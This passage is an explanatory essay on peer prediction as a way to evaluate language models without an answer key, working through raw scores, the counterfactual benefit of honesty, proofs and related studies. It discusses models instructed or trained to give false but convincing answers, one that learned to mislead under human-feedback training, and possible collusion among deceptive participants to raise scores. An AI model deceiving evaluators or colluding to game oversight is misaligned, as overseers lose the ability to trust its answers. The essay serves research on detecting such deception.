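# Predicting honesty in peer prediction evaluations: raw scores and the counterfactual benefit of honest reporting

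## What does a peer prediction evaluation score?

Peer prediction scores answers without an answer key. Several participants answer the same question, and a participant's score depends on how much its answer helps a third party predict what another participant answered. Economists devised the method to get honest ratings from people. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted it to large language models, which generate text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. They wanted an evaluation in which a small model would help separate honest answers from deceptive ones, even though a more capable model could easily fool it.

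### Answers that nobody can check

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) starts from product reviews, referee reports and similar ratings. A rater may hold back a bad review out of kindness or fear of retaliation. The obvious remedy is to pay raters for accuracy, but this requires an outcome to check ratings against, as one checks a forecast against the weather. Often there is no usable outcome. "Quality" may have no objective measure. A product's breakdown rate is objective, but only the owners know it. An admissions committee member with an effective veto can always make the outcome match her negative rating, and some outcomes arrive too late to motivate raters.

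When a language model has more knowledge than its evaluator, the evaluator may be unable to identify the right answer, even if one exists. A common shortcut, LLM-as-a-judge, is to have another model grade the answers. But the judge can only grade answers within its abilities, and a more capable model can write a false answer that reads well. Qiu and colleagues found that such judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

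In peer prediction, nobody grades the answers. Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea in their slides with a geometry puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3; how many full turns does it make? The correct answer is 4, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn, but it is tempting to answer 3, the ratio of the radii. Suppose everyone in a room answers and then guesses what the others answered. Someone who has worked out 4 can easily see that most people will say 3, while someone who believes 3 has little reason to expect a 4. An onlooker who knows no geometry can therefore learn something about who knows more by seeing who can predict whose answers.

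But that onlooker assumes everyone is honest. Suppose a rule rewards Alice for predicting Bob well and for being hard to predict herself. She can score well by forecasting Bob honestly and answering the geometry question at random. The fix in the slides is to have Alice answer but not forecast. A third person, Carol, uses Alice's answer to forecast Bob's, and Alice earns more the more her answer helps.

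### Why agreement is the wrong thing to pay for

Paying people for agreeing with each other would be simpler, but it can reward dishonest reports. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller of excellent reputation. She still expects the next buyer to have a good experience, so if she is paid for agreement, she will report a good one too.

They solve this by converting each report into a forecast of one other person's report, then scoring the forecast. One way to score it is the *logarithmic scoring rule*, which gives a forecast the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. The score is 0 if that probability was 1, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The rule is *strictly proper*, meaning a forecaster's expected score is highest when, and only when, the forecast matches her beliefs.

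In their worked example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers of a good product have a pleasant experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that another buyer has a pleasant experience is 0.54 if the first buyer's was unpleasant and 0.71 if it was pleasant. The first buyer's report of her own experience counts as the corresponding forecast.

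| Her report | Forecast that the peer reports "pleasant" | Score if the peer does | Score if the peer reports "unpleasant" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant (honest) | 0.54 | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Pleasant (false) | 0.71 | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

If the score simply rewarded agreement, she would report "pleasant", since her peer is slightly more likely to report that. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is 0.06 higher if she reports honestly. But if her peer reports "pleasant", which is the more likely case, she would have scored higher by falsely reporting "pleasant" too. The guarantee that honesty scores best applies to expected scores and assumes that the peer is honest.

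The method required whoever ran it to know in advance how people's experiences are correlated (the 85% and 45% above). Much of the later research avoids this requirement. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks the participants themselves to forecast their peers' answers. Multi-task methods ask the same people many similar questions and use the correlations in their reports. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) introduced one that handles questions with more than two possible answers.

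Neither approach works well for free text, because there are so many possible answers. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to supply the forecast, since such a model can already roughly predict which texts go together. The basic mechanism shows the model one reviewer's report on a paper and scores that report by the log-probability the model then assigns to another reviewer's report.

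### Source, target and expert

The 2026 evaluation takes its roles from *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023). In the paper's example, three friends have watched a political debate. One, the *expert*, forecasts whom another, the *target*, will name as the winner. The expert then hears the opinion of the third friend, the *source*, and forecasts again. In the mechanism relevant here, the source's reward is how much the second forecast improves on the first.

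Qiu and colleagues fill the roles with models. The models under evaluation are the participants, and they take turns as source and target. The experts are a separate group and may be much weaker. In one experiment a single expert with 135 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) worked with participants of 8 billion. In each round one expert $j$ assigns a probability to the target's answer $A_t$, once without the source's answer $A_s$ and once with it. The source's score, the *raw score* from here on, adds up the rise in log-probability over all targets and experts:

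$$S_s=\sum_{t\neq s}\;\sum_{j}\Big[\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\Big]$$

The conditional term is the logarithmic score of the expert's informed forecast, and Lu and colleagues use a term of that kind by itself. The subtracted term is the score of the unaided forecast. The source's answer cannot affect the unaided forecast, so subtracting this term does not change the source's incentives. The subtraction makes the overall score positive when the source's answer helped the experts and negative when they would have done better without it.

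As printed, the algorithm lets the target range over all $n$ participants. With $m$ experts, this makes $n^2m$ rounds per question, including some that pair a participant with itself, so that the expert would have to predict an answer it has just read. The proof and a variant of the algorithm in the appendix leave these rounds out, and so does the formula above. With four participants and one expert, that means 12 rounds per question instead of 16.

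Targets receive no score for being predictable. But each participant gives only one answer, which is used as the source's answer in some rounds and the target's in others, so the participant cannot prepare a special answer for the rounds in which it is scored. The experts have their own score, the sum of their two log-probabilities, which would give an expert being trained a reason to report its probabilities faithfully. Qiu and colleagues did not use this score in their experiments and used the experts' probabilities as given.

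The scores are relative. They rank participants who answered the same questions before the same experts, so a score of 5, for example, has no meaning outside that group.

### Reading a probability off a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) at every step of a text. So we can compute the log-probability an expert assigns to a finished answer by feeding it the answer and adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens, without asking it in words how likely the answer is.

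For the informed forecast, Qiu and colleagues use a prompt in which two students, Alice (the source) and Bob (the target), answer questions independently. The prompt begins with three randomly selected earlier questions and both students' answers, to show the expert how Bob tends to answer and how his answers relate to Alice's. It then gives the question under evaluation, Alice's answer and an empty slot for Bob's. The program fills the slot with Bob's exact answer and records the log-probability that the expert assigns to that text. The prompt for the unaided forecast has the same structure but omits Alice and her answers.

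Unlike the other prompt, the informed prompt includes Alice's answers to the three earlier questions as well as the answer under evaluation. Part of any change in log-probability may therefore come from the earlier answers, which makes a score of zero harder to interpret than the formula suggests.

The answers include the reasoning and typically run to between 300 and 1,000 words, so most of the log-probability comes from Bob's wording and line of argument, and little of it from his conclusion. This lets the method score free-form reasoning, where counting votes for each answer would be useless, but it also lets superficial similarity affect the score. Lu and colleagues warned that a language model used as the predictor may score two texts higher for sharing a style, so they had a model rephrase and summarise the reviews before scoring them. The clean-up step that Qiu and colleagues describe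 has the narrower purpose of removing caveats, gibberish and any admission that an answer is false.

### One round in numbers

In an example with made-up probabilities, the target has answered C to a multiple-choice question with four options. Without the source's answer, the expert cannot tell which option the target chose and gives C a probability of 0.25.

- The source answers honestly, and the expert's probability for C rises to 0.60. The source earns ln 0.60 − ln 0.25 = ln 2.4, about 0.88.
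- The source instead argues persuasively for B, which it believes to be false, and the probability of C falls to 0.10. The source earns ln 0.10 − ln 0.25 = ln 0.4, about −0.92.

The score depends on the target having answered C, whether or not C is correct, so the expert never had to decide if it was. If the target had answered B, a persuasive case for B might well have given the expert a better score, which is why collusion among deceptive participants is a worry.

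The score can also fall further than it can rise. The source's highest possible score in this round is ln 4, about 1.39, which it would get by making the expert certain of C. An answer that lowered the expert's probability of C to 0.01 would score −3.22.

Information theory has a name for what the round estimates. The *pointwise mutual information* of two answers is the logarithm of how much likelier they are together than they would be if they were independent:

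$$\mathrm{pmi}(a_s;a_t)=\log\frac{P(a_s,a_t)}{P(a_s)\,P(a_t)}=\log\frac{P(a_t\mid a_s)}{P(a_t)}$$

The score of one round is the right-hand form with the expert's probabilities in place of the true ones. The expert estimates that the source's honest answer makes C 2.4 times as likely. Qiu and colleagues ask, when Alice and Bob both answer D, how much of their agreement comes from both finding the truth and how much is coincidence. An expert with badly wrong probabilities will estimate this badly, so the raw score will be wrong too.

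### Honest answers and honest incentives

In the theory, every participant has a personal answer, the one it actually believes. Reporting that answer is honest, even if it is wrong, and reporting an altered version is deceptive. Researchers cannot observe a model's personal answer, so experiments use a substitute called the *honesty label*, which records whether an answer came from a participant with honest or deceptive instructions or training. In the main tests of deception by Qiu and colleagues, the participants are copies of one model, some prompted to give honest answers and the others to give false but extremely convincing ones. A further test uses a model that had learned to mislead during ordinary training on human feedback. The label is not used to calculate the raw score, only to check afterwards whether scores and honesty are related. It is somewhat imprecise, since a model told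 to deceive may fail and give the correct answer.

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when no participant expects to gain by misreporting while the others report honestly, which makes honest reporting by everyone a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues prove that their evaluation has this property if all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related. They also give an approximate version for large, varied groups whose beliefs differ. In the proof, one participant changes its answer while the others keep theirs. The table above makes the same comparison, with −0.69 and −0.75 as one buyer's expected scores for two different answers, and 0.88 and −0.92 as one source's.

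We can compare the scores of an honest participant and a deceptive participant in the same run. We can also compare the score a participant gets for an honest answer with the score it would get for a deceptive one, keeping everyone else's answers fixed. Incentive compatibility is a guarantee about only the second comparison.

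## Why can the raw score mislead about honesty?

A participant's raw score is high when its answers help experts predict what the other participants said. Both lying and ignorance usually make answers less helpful, so a participant who knows a lot and occasionally lies can score higher on average than one who knows little and never lies.

### A liar who outranks an honest participant

A made-up example shows how much the raw score can mislead. All the questions are yes/no, and either answer is equally likely to be right. Dana works out the right answer 95% of the time and Eli 60%. The targets are honest, and they are right 90% of the time. Everyone's mistakes are independent. Deceiving means reporting the opposite of what one believes. The expert knows how accurate each participant is and treats every report as honest.

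If Dana is honest, she agrees with a target when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. So when she says "yes", the expert's probability that the target said "yes" rises from 0.50 to 0.86. She scores ln(0.86/0.50), about 0.54, if the target said "yes", and ln(0.14/0.50), about −1.27, if it said "no". If she lies, the two possible scores are the same, but she disagrees with the target 86% of the time. Eli's scores follow in the same way from his 0.58 chance of agreeing with a target.

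| | Dana (95% accurate) | Eli (60% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the target's answer matches | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Score if it differs | −1.27 | −0.17 |
| Average score for an honest answer | 0.288 | 0.013 |
| Average score for a lie | −1.019 | −0.039 |
| Gain from honesty on one question | 1.31 | 0.05 |

Suppose Dana lies on 15% of the questions and Eli never lies. Dana averages 0.85 × 0.288 − 0.15 × 1.019, or about 0.092 per target, seven times Eli's 0.013. She could lie on 20% of the questions and still rank above him.

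The incentives work as the theory predicts, since Dana and Eli both score best by being honest. Dana loses about 1.31 on each target she lies about, and Eli would lose about 0.05 by lying. The ranking doesn't show this because most of the difference between their scores comes from what they know.

Having the expert account for lying would not help. If it gave Dana's answers slightly less weight because she lied on 15% of questions, her average score would rise to 0.133, since her lies would mislead it less. In the extreme case where a participant is known to always lie, the expert can reverse the participant's answers, which then score as well as honest ones would.

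Single answers are no easier to judge by their raw scores. Dana gets a negative score for 14% of her honest answers and 86% of her lies, so a negative score is good evidence that she lied. Eli gets one for 42% of honest answers and 58% of lies, so it is only weak evidence that Eli lied.

### Targets, questions and experts

Dana's honest answers don't earn a fixed score either. Her average falls from 0.288 to 0.016 when the same answers are scored against targets who are right 60% of the time instead of 90%. These targets make so many mistakes that even the right answer barely helps to predict what they'll say.

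Qiu and colleagues raise a related problem in their slides. Alice gains nothing by reporting information that has no bearing on what anyone else will say. They suggest making the group large and diverse, so that she can never be sure she is the only one who knows it, but they regard this as a heuristic and not a robust solution.

The raw score also depends on how easy the question is and how much the expert already knows. If the question is so easy that the expert already gives the target's answer a probability of 0.98, no source can score more than ln(1/0.98), about 0.02, in that round. Now suppose the expert in the example knew the right answer to every question. Because mistakes are independent, Dana's answer would add nothing to its forecast of a target's answer, and she would score zero whether she was honest or not. Qiu and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why weak experts can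 be so useful. They compare the expert to a juror, who depends much less on an informant's testimony if he can work out the case himself.

Giving everyone the same questions and experts removes some of these differences, but the targets still differ because nobody is their own target. If Dana and Eli are in the same group, Eli is one of Dana's targets and Dana is one of Eli's.

### With a coherent expert, two participants must tie

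Qiu and colleagues apply to their score the intuition from the rolling-circle puzzle that a source can help the expert predict a target less informed than itself, but not a better-informed one. If the score worked like this, the better-informed of two participants would score higher.

It doesn't work like this if the expert's probabilities are *coherent*, meaning that they all come from one joint distribution over everybody's answers. The derivation is not in the paper, but it needs only the definition of conditional probability:

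$$\log\frac{\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)}{\Pr(A_t)}=\log\frac{\Pr(A_s,A_t)}{\Pr(A_s)\Pr(A_t)}=\log\frac{\Pr(A_s\mid A_t)}{\Pr(A_s)}$$

The left-hand side is what participant $s$ earns with $t$ as its target, and the right-hand side is what $t$ earns with $s$ as its target. Both equal the middle expression, the pointwise mutual information of the two answers, which doesn't depend on which participant was the source. So if there are only two participants, they tie on every question, whatever they know and whether or not they are honest.

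For example, say Alice has seen a playing card's suit and Bob has seen only its colour. Alice's report raises the expert's probability for Bob's answer from 1/2 to 1, and Bob's report raises the expert's probability for Alice's answer from 1/4 to 1/2. Each report doubles a probability, so each earns ln 2, about 0.69, even though Bob knows strictly less than Alice.

The intuition is right that the expert ends up certain of Bob's answer and still unsure of Alice's. But the raw score measures improvement over an unaided forecast, and Alice's answer was harder to predict to begin with. In the slides by Qiu and colleagues, the intuition belongs to an earlier design in which Alice and Bob forecast each other directly. That design doesn't subtract an unaided forecast, so the asymmetry remains.

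One could try to bring the asymmetry back by dropping the subtraction and paying each source $\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)$ alone. With two participants and a coherent expert, the difference between their scores would then be

$$\log \Pr(A_2\mid A_1)-\log \Pr(A_1\mid A_2)=\log \Pr(A_2)-\log \Pr(A_1)$$

and the participant with the less expected answer would win. In the puzzle about the rolling circle, this favours the person who says 4 over the person who says 3. It would favour someone who says 17 even more. So the subtraction can change who ranks first, even though it leaves everyone's incentives as they were.

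In a larger group, the same symmetry removes one term from every comparison. Writing $\mathrm{pmi}_j$ for the pointwise mutual information according to expert $j$, the difference between the scores of participants 1 and 2 is

$$S_1-S_2=\sum_{t\neq 1,2}\;\sum_j\Big[\mathrm{pmi}_j(A_1;A_t)-\mathrm{pmi}_j(A_2;A_t)\Big]$$

What participants 1 and 2 reveal about each other counts equally in both scores, so it cancels when the scores are compared. The difference depends only on how each of them relates to the rest of the group, so the group's make-up matters a great deal, and a lying majority can reverse the ranking.

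Lying can lower a participant's score even when the scores tie. Suppose Dana is in a group of two with Tom, who is honest and right 90% of the time. Both know that the answer to a question is "yes", but Dana says "no". Their answers differ, so both score −1.27. If she had been honest, both would have scored 0.54. Her lie lowered both scores by 1.81, so comparing them doesn't show that she lied or that lying hurt her score.

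Language models are not coherent experts, however, and in practice pairs do not tie. Qiu and colleagues ran an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model against each other, for 36 combinations of expert and participant model. The share of questions on which the honest copy scored higher ranged from 44% to 81%. It was above half in 35 of the 36 combinations, though in one of those it was only 50.1%.

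A coherent expert shown only the two answers would have produced ties throughout. The differences could instead come from the earlier answers in the prompt, which may not reveal the same information in both directions, or from the expert's own inconsistency. The expert produces one probability after seeing Alice's answer and another after seeing Bob's, and next-word training does not force the two to fit a single joint distribution. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of inconsistency in language models' probabilistic beliefs more generally.

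The honest copy wins in 35 of 36 combinations, which is encouraging and too often to be luck. But the theory assumes a coherent expert, so it doesn't explain why an expert's incoherence should favour honest participants. Until the source of this advantage is known, it is hard to say whether it would hold for a new pair of models.

### Honest models of different sizes

Like the fictional Dana and Eli, real models also differ in score when none of them is lying. Qiu and colleagues used three Llama 3.1 models as participants, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and did not instruct any of them to deceive. The expert was a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and the 37,079 questions covered 85 subject areas. The participants' scores tended to rise with model size.

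Qiu and colleagues count this as a success, which it is if the aim is to find better answers, but it is a problem if the aim is to find honest ones. Someone who saw a gap like this between two models, without knowing whether either was honest, could not attribute it to lying. The result is odder still because, given the cancellation and a coherent expert, the 405-billion model could beat the 70-billion one only if its answers were a better guide to what the 8-billion model says.

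They also used answer keys to compare scores with accuracy. When they averaged both over each subject, with one data point for each model in each subject, the correlation was 0.50. It was 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and 0.33 elsewhere. The differences between individual fields were much larger:

| Field | Correlation between mean score and mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
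| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, higher scores went with *lower* accuracy. Qiu and colleagues don't say how many data points they had for each field, so this figure may rest on only a few. Even so, the raw score is a fair guide to accuracy in biology but seems to be no guide in the humanities.

The choice of expert matters at least as much. In another test, the participants were three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Qiu and colleagues used experts of different sizes and correlated each answer's score with whether the answer was correct. They did the same for the grades given by an LLM judge.

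| Size of expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| LLM-as-a-judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers got higher peer prediction scores than right ones on average. Qiu and colleagues caution that the correlations between score and correctness are all low because a correlation between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label stays below 1 even if the score separates right from wrong perfectly. This is true, but it explains only part of the pattern. If the scores were bell-shaped and perfectly separated the right half of the answers from the wrong half, the correlation would still be about 0.80, and the best judge reached only 0.24. The effect also can't turn a positive correlation into a negative one, and the 95% confidence interval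 for the 7-billion-parameter expert runs from −0.17 to −0.15.

Qiu and colleagues don't explain why a better expert would reward wrong answers, but shared mistakes could produce this result. Suppose two honest participants answer yes/no questions, and the expert already has the correct answers. Each participant is right 60% of the time. They are both right on 50% of the questions and both wrong on 30%, so their mistakes tend to coincide. One participant's answer therefore helps the expert predict whether the other is right. A correct answer raises the expert's probability that the other participant is also correct from 0.60 to 0.83. A wrong answer raises its probability that the other is also wrong from 0.40 to 0.75, which is a larger change. On average, a wrong answer scores 0.25 and a correct one 0.13.

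Still, neither participant could gain by lying. Either one would score about −0.6 on average if it reported the opposite of what it believed, whether its belief was right or wrong. So with an expert like this, wrong answers would score higher than right ones, but participants would still have good reason to be honest. This is a guess at what happened with the 7-billion-parameter expert, but three of the four participants came from one model family, and models in the same family are likely to make the same mistakes.

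### Errors that models share

There is considerable evidence that language models make the same mistakes. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models from three families, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, on a standard set of mathematics problems. On 53% of the questions that more than one model got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses data from two public leaderboards, with 349 and 71 models, and finds that errors are more strongly correlated among the more accurate models.

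Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested models on questions with no correct answer. They showed the models strings of 32 random characters and had them choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed well beyond chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If all four letters were equally popular, two models with a kappa of 0.35 would choose the same letter 51% of the time instead of 25%. An expert that knew this could award each of them about 0.16 per question on average for a shared habit that has nothing to do with the truth. That is more than Dana earned with her occasional lies and twelve times what Eli earned by always being honest.

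In the same study, models were better at predicting what other models would say than at telling what was true, which is a concern for any method that rewards predictability. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested ways of choosing an answer from many votes, mostly on yes/no questions, and did not test peer prediction scores on long written answers. Their results show that models' answers are less independent than one would like, but not how much this distorts the scores.

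Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, a closer relative of peer prediction, did no better. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), Liu had four language models judge 871 code review items and applied several versions of the method. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote, though the same versions lowered calibration error (the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy) by 21 to 32%. The loss in accuracy is small, but Liu's explanation for it matters more here than its size. The truth serum assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once we know the truth, one voter's answer doesn't help us predict another's. Models trained on much the same text don't satisfy this assumption.

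Agreement isn't always a bad sign, though. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an experiment in which several models chose among 12 candidate answers to each reasoning problem. Choosing by consensus across different models worked better than using a single model as the checker. Consensus worked because the models' errors differed enough, but the errors they shared limited how well it could do. Qiu and colleagues found high correlations between score and accuracy in mathematics and physics. Wrong answers may vary more in those fields, but nobody has shown that this explains the correlations.

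Shared errors affect the ranking of models more than their incentive to be honest. The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes shared beliefs about how answers are related but, unlike the truth serum's proof, does not require conditional independence. A model that sincerely holds a popular misconception does best by reporting it, and will get a good score. An equally accurate and honest model whose mistakes are independent will score lower. In the example with the expert that knew the truth, the two participants with overlapping mistakes average 0.18 over all questions, while a participant with independent mistakes averages zero.

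Qiu and colleagues repeated their deception tests with participants from different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, because similarity might have driven their results. They found similar trends. This is some evidence that the scores reflect more than resemblance to a majority, but it doesn't make scores comparable between models that differ in ability or in the mistakes they make.

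### Can a payment double as a measurement?

Economists have had the same problem with people. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) observe that almost all researchers on peer prediction had studied whether the payments encourage honesty, and few had studied whether a person's payment is a good measure of the quality of their reports. They call this second property *measurement integrity*, and payments can have it to different degrees. Payments might only sort people into above and below average, they might rank everyone correctly, or the size of a difference in payment might even reflect the size of the difference in quality.

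Burrell and Schoenebeck's application is a course in which students grade each other's work and receive a grade for their grading. They point out that it isn't enough for this grade to be right on average, because an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. Incentive compatibility concerns the grade a student can expect before the answers are in, but a student who gets an F cares about the actual grade.

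Burrell and Schoenebeck tested the payment rules by simulating semesters with 500 students and up to 15 assignments. Each student graded four pieces of work per assignment. Some students were more careful than others, and some were too generous or too harsh, but in this part of the study everyone reported honestly. Because the simulation generated the true grades, they could check whether the students with the highest payments had graded most accurately.

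The best measure of students' accuracy was a simple baseline that rewarded them for being close to the average grade given by everyone who had marked the same piece of work. Over many assignments, its rewards followed accuracy almost perfectly. Most of the peer prediction methods did worse than even giving students 1 when their grade matched a classmate's and 0 when it didn't.

One of these methods is closely related to the raw score. It scores two reports on the same piece of work by their pointwise mutual information, minus a penalty for reports that would go together even on different pieces of work. The standard version estimates the probabilities it needs from the grades themselves, and it was among the methods that measured quality poorly. The method did much better when Burrell and Schoenebeck supplied a statistical model of how generous and reliable each grader was, and that version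 mostly beat rewarding matches.

A repeat of the test used about 10,900 real grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. The results were noisier, but the same five methods ranked highest: the simple baseline, the baseline with the statistical model, paying for matches, and two peer prediction methods with the statistical model.

Burrell and Schoenebeck attribute much of the failure to a lack of data, since a student grades only a few pieces of work per assignment. Chance matters less for a language model used as an expert, because it doesn't have to estimate its probabilities from a handful of grades and an evaluation can include thousands of questions. But more questions wouldn't help Eli, because his average would settle at 0.013 and Dana's at 0.092. The study's statistical model also helped by accounting for differences between graders, which the raw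 score doesn't do.

Burrell and Schoenebeck also found that the payment rules that measured quality best were among the easiest to exploit. Paying students for being close to the average grade identifies the accurate graders very well if everyone is honest, but it gives each student a reason to move their grades towards what they expect others to report. Burrell and Schoenebeck found the same trade-off in other methods that nobody had studied before.

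## How is the counterfactual benefit of honesty calculated?

The counterfactual benefit of honesty is the score a participant gets for an honest answer minus the score it would get for a deceptive answer to the same question, with everyone else's answers unchanged. Comparing Dana with Eli did not separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of lying. The counterfactual benefit instead compares Dana's score for an honest answer with her own score for a deceptive one, keeping her knowledge, the question, the expert and the targets the same.

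The calculation has four steps:

1. Get an honest and a deceptive answer to the question from the same participant. A model can supply both if it is prompted first to be honest and then to deceive.
2. Store one answer from each of the other participants and use these answers throughout.
3. Calculate the participant's raw score with the honest answer, and again with the deceptive one.
4. Subtract the second score from the first.

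A positive result means the participant did better by being honest, and a negative one means it would have done better by lying.

### The unaided forecast cancels

Both raw scores subtract the same score for the expert's unaided forecast, $\log\Pr_j(A_t)$, so it disappears when we take the difference. With $A_s^H$ for the source's honest answer and $A_s^D$ for its deceptive one, the benefit is

$$B_s=\sum_{t\neq s}\;\sum_j \log\frac{\Pr_j(A_t\mid A_s^H)}{\Pr_j(A_t\mid A_s^D)}$$

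In the earlier round with made-up probabilities, the target answered C. The expert gave C a probability of 0.60 after the honest answer and 0.10 after the persuasive lie, so the benefit of honesty is ln(0.60/0.10) = ln 6, or about 1.79. This result doesn't depend on the expert's unaided probability of 0.25. If that probability had been 0.05 or 0.50 instead, both raw scores would change, but not the difference between them.

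The counterfactual benefit avoids one of the problems with the raw score. Dropping the unaided term can change which participant ranks first by raw score, but it does not change the counterfactual benefit.

### Why honesty pays on average

The benefit of honesty can be negative in a single round. Suppose Dana believes the answer to a yes/no question is "yes". An honest target agrees with her 86% of the time, and when they agree, she gains ln(0.86/0.14), or about 1.82, by being honest. The other 14% of the time, she loses the same amount. On average she gains 0.86 × 1.82 − 0.14 × 1.82, or about 1.31, as in the earlier table.

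The same reasoning works for any number of possible answers. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the target answers $x$, given what the source really believes, and let $p'(x)$ be the probability the expert would calculate if it took the source's lie at face value. If the target is honest and everyone shares the same beliefs about how answers are related, the expert's forecast after an honest answer is exactly $p$. The expected benefit for one target and one expert is then

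$$\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)}=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\;\ge\;0$$

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from $p'$ to $p$, a standard measure of how much worse one does by forecasting $p'$ when the truth is $p$. It can't be negative, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average:

$$\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}\;\le\;\log\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}\;\le\;\log 1=0$$

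Reversing the sign gives the result. Since it holds for every target and every expert, it also holds for their sum.

This property also makes the logarithmic rule strictly proper. The source in a peer prediction evaluation reports an answer rather than probabilities, and its answer determines which forecast the expert makes.

Qiu and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a slightly different divergence. It conditions the target's answer on all the other participants' answers, although the expert's forecast in the formula uses only the source's answer. If we fix the other participants' answers, the average benefit can be negative, so this step is not quite right as printed. Averaging over those answers as well gives the divergence above, and the conclusion still holds.

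The expected benefit of honesty over a clear lie can be exactly zero. Suppose Alice has seen that a playing card is a heart, while Bob has seen only its colour. If Alice says "diamonds", the expert still predicts with certainty that Bob will say "red", so the lie doesn't lower her score. If a third participant has also seen the suit, Alice's lie leads the expert to give that participant's answer, "hearts", a probability of zero, and her score has no lower limit. The benefit therefore depends on how much a lie worsens predictions of what others will say, and a serious lie about something nobody else knows may not lower the score.

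### What incentive compatibility guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove incentive compatibility in Theorem 1 when participants and experts share a prior, meaning the same joint distribution over everyone's personal answers. If all the others are honest, no participant's expected counterfactual benefit is negative. The proof calculates this expected benefit by subtracting a participant's expected score for a misreport from its expected score for honesty.

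The theorem covers every rule for turning a personal answer into a different report, but an experiment tests only the lies a model tells under one prompt or after one kind of training. If the average benefit is positive, honesty scored higher than those lies on average, but some other lie might still have scored higher than honesty. If the average benefit is clearly negative in a group where everyone else is honest, at least one of the theorem's assumptions has failed.

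In the second part of the theorem, Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score than the honest one. This addresses a common worry, described by Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, that a peer prediction method may have several equilibria, including some that give high scores but reveal no information. If all participants gave the same stock answer to every question, for example, nobody's answer would improve a forecast and everyone would score zero. The proof uses the *data processing inequality*, which states that altering two answers separately can't increase how much one reveals about the other.

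If everyone swaps "yes" and "no", and the experts know it, all the participants score as well as they would by being honest. Anyone who then starts telling the truth alone will mislead the experts and score worse. So the benefit of honesty can be negative even for a perfectly Bayesian group, if the group has settled on lying.

### Experts with different beliefs

A shared prior is a strong assumption. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, call it a significant obstacle to using the original peer prediction method, even with human raters. Feng, Yu and Chen, in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, point to another assumption, that participants are Bayesian. Neither assumption is likely to hold when the expert is a model with 135 million parameters and the participants are models with 8 billion.

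We can still work out when honesty pays. Let $p$ be the actual distribution of the target's answers, given what the source believes. Let $q_H$ be the expert's forecast after the honest answer and $q_D$ its forecast after the deceptive one. The expected benefit is

$$\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{q_H(x)}{q_D(x)}=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_D)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_H)$$

This formula isn't in the paper, but it follows from adding and subtracting $\log p(x)$. It means that honesty has a positive benefit if the honest answer gives the expert a better forecast of the target than the lie does. The benefit can be positive even if the expert is poorly calibrated. Suppose the expert underestimates Dana's reliability, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 when she says "yes" and 0.40 when she says "no", instead of 0.86 and 0.14. Her expected benefit falls from 1.31 to 0.29, but it is still positive. It would be negative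 if the expert treated her answers as usually wrong.

In Theorem 2, Qiu and colleagues instead assume that the priors of participants and experts are drawn independently from a single population of priors. One expert with unusual beliefs could give a participant a reason to lie, if the participant knew how to exploit those beliefs. In a large and varied pool, a lie tailored to a few individuals no longer benefits the participant.

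The theorem needs two limits on how extreme beliefs can be. $I_0$ is the largest pointwise mutual information, positive or negative, that any prior in the population gives to a pair of answers. $L_0$ is the largest gap between two priors in the log-probability of the same answer. With $|\mathcal A|$ possible answers, the theorem requires the number of experts $m$ and the number of participants $n$ each to satisfy

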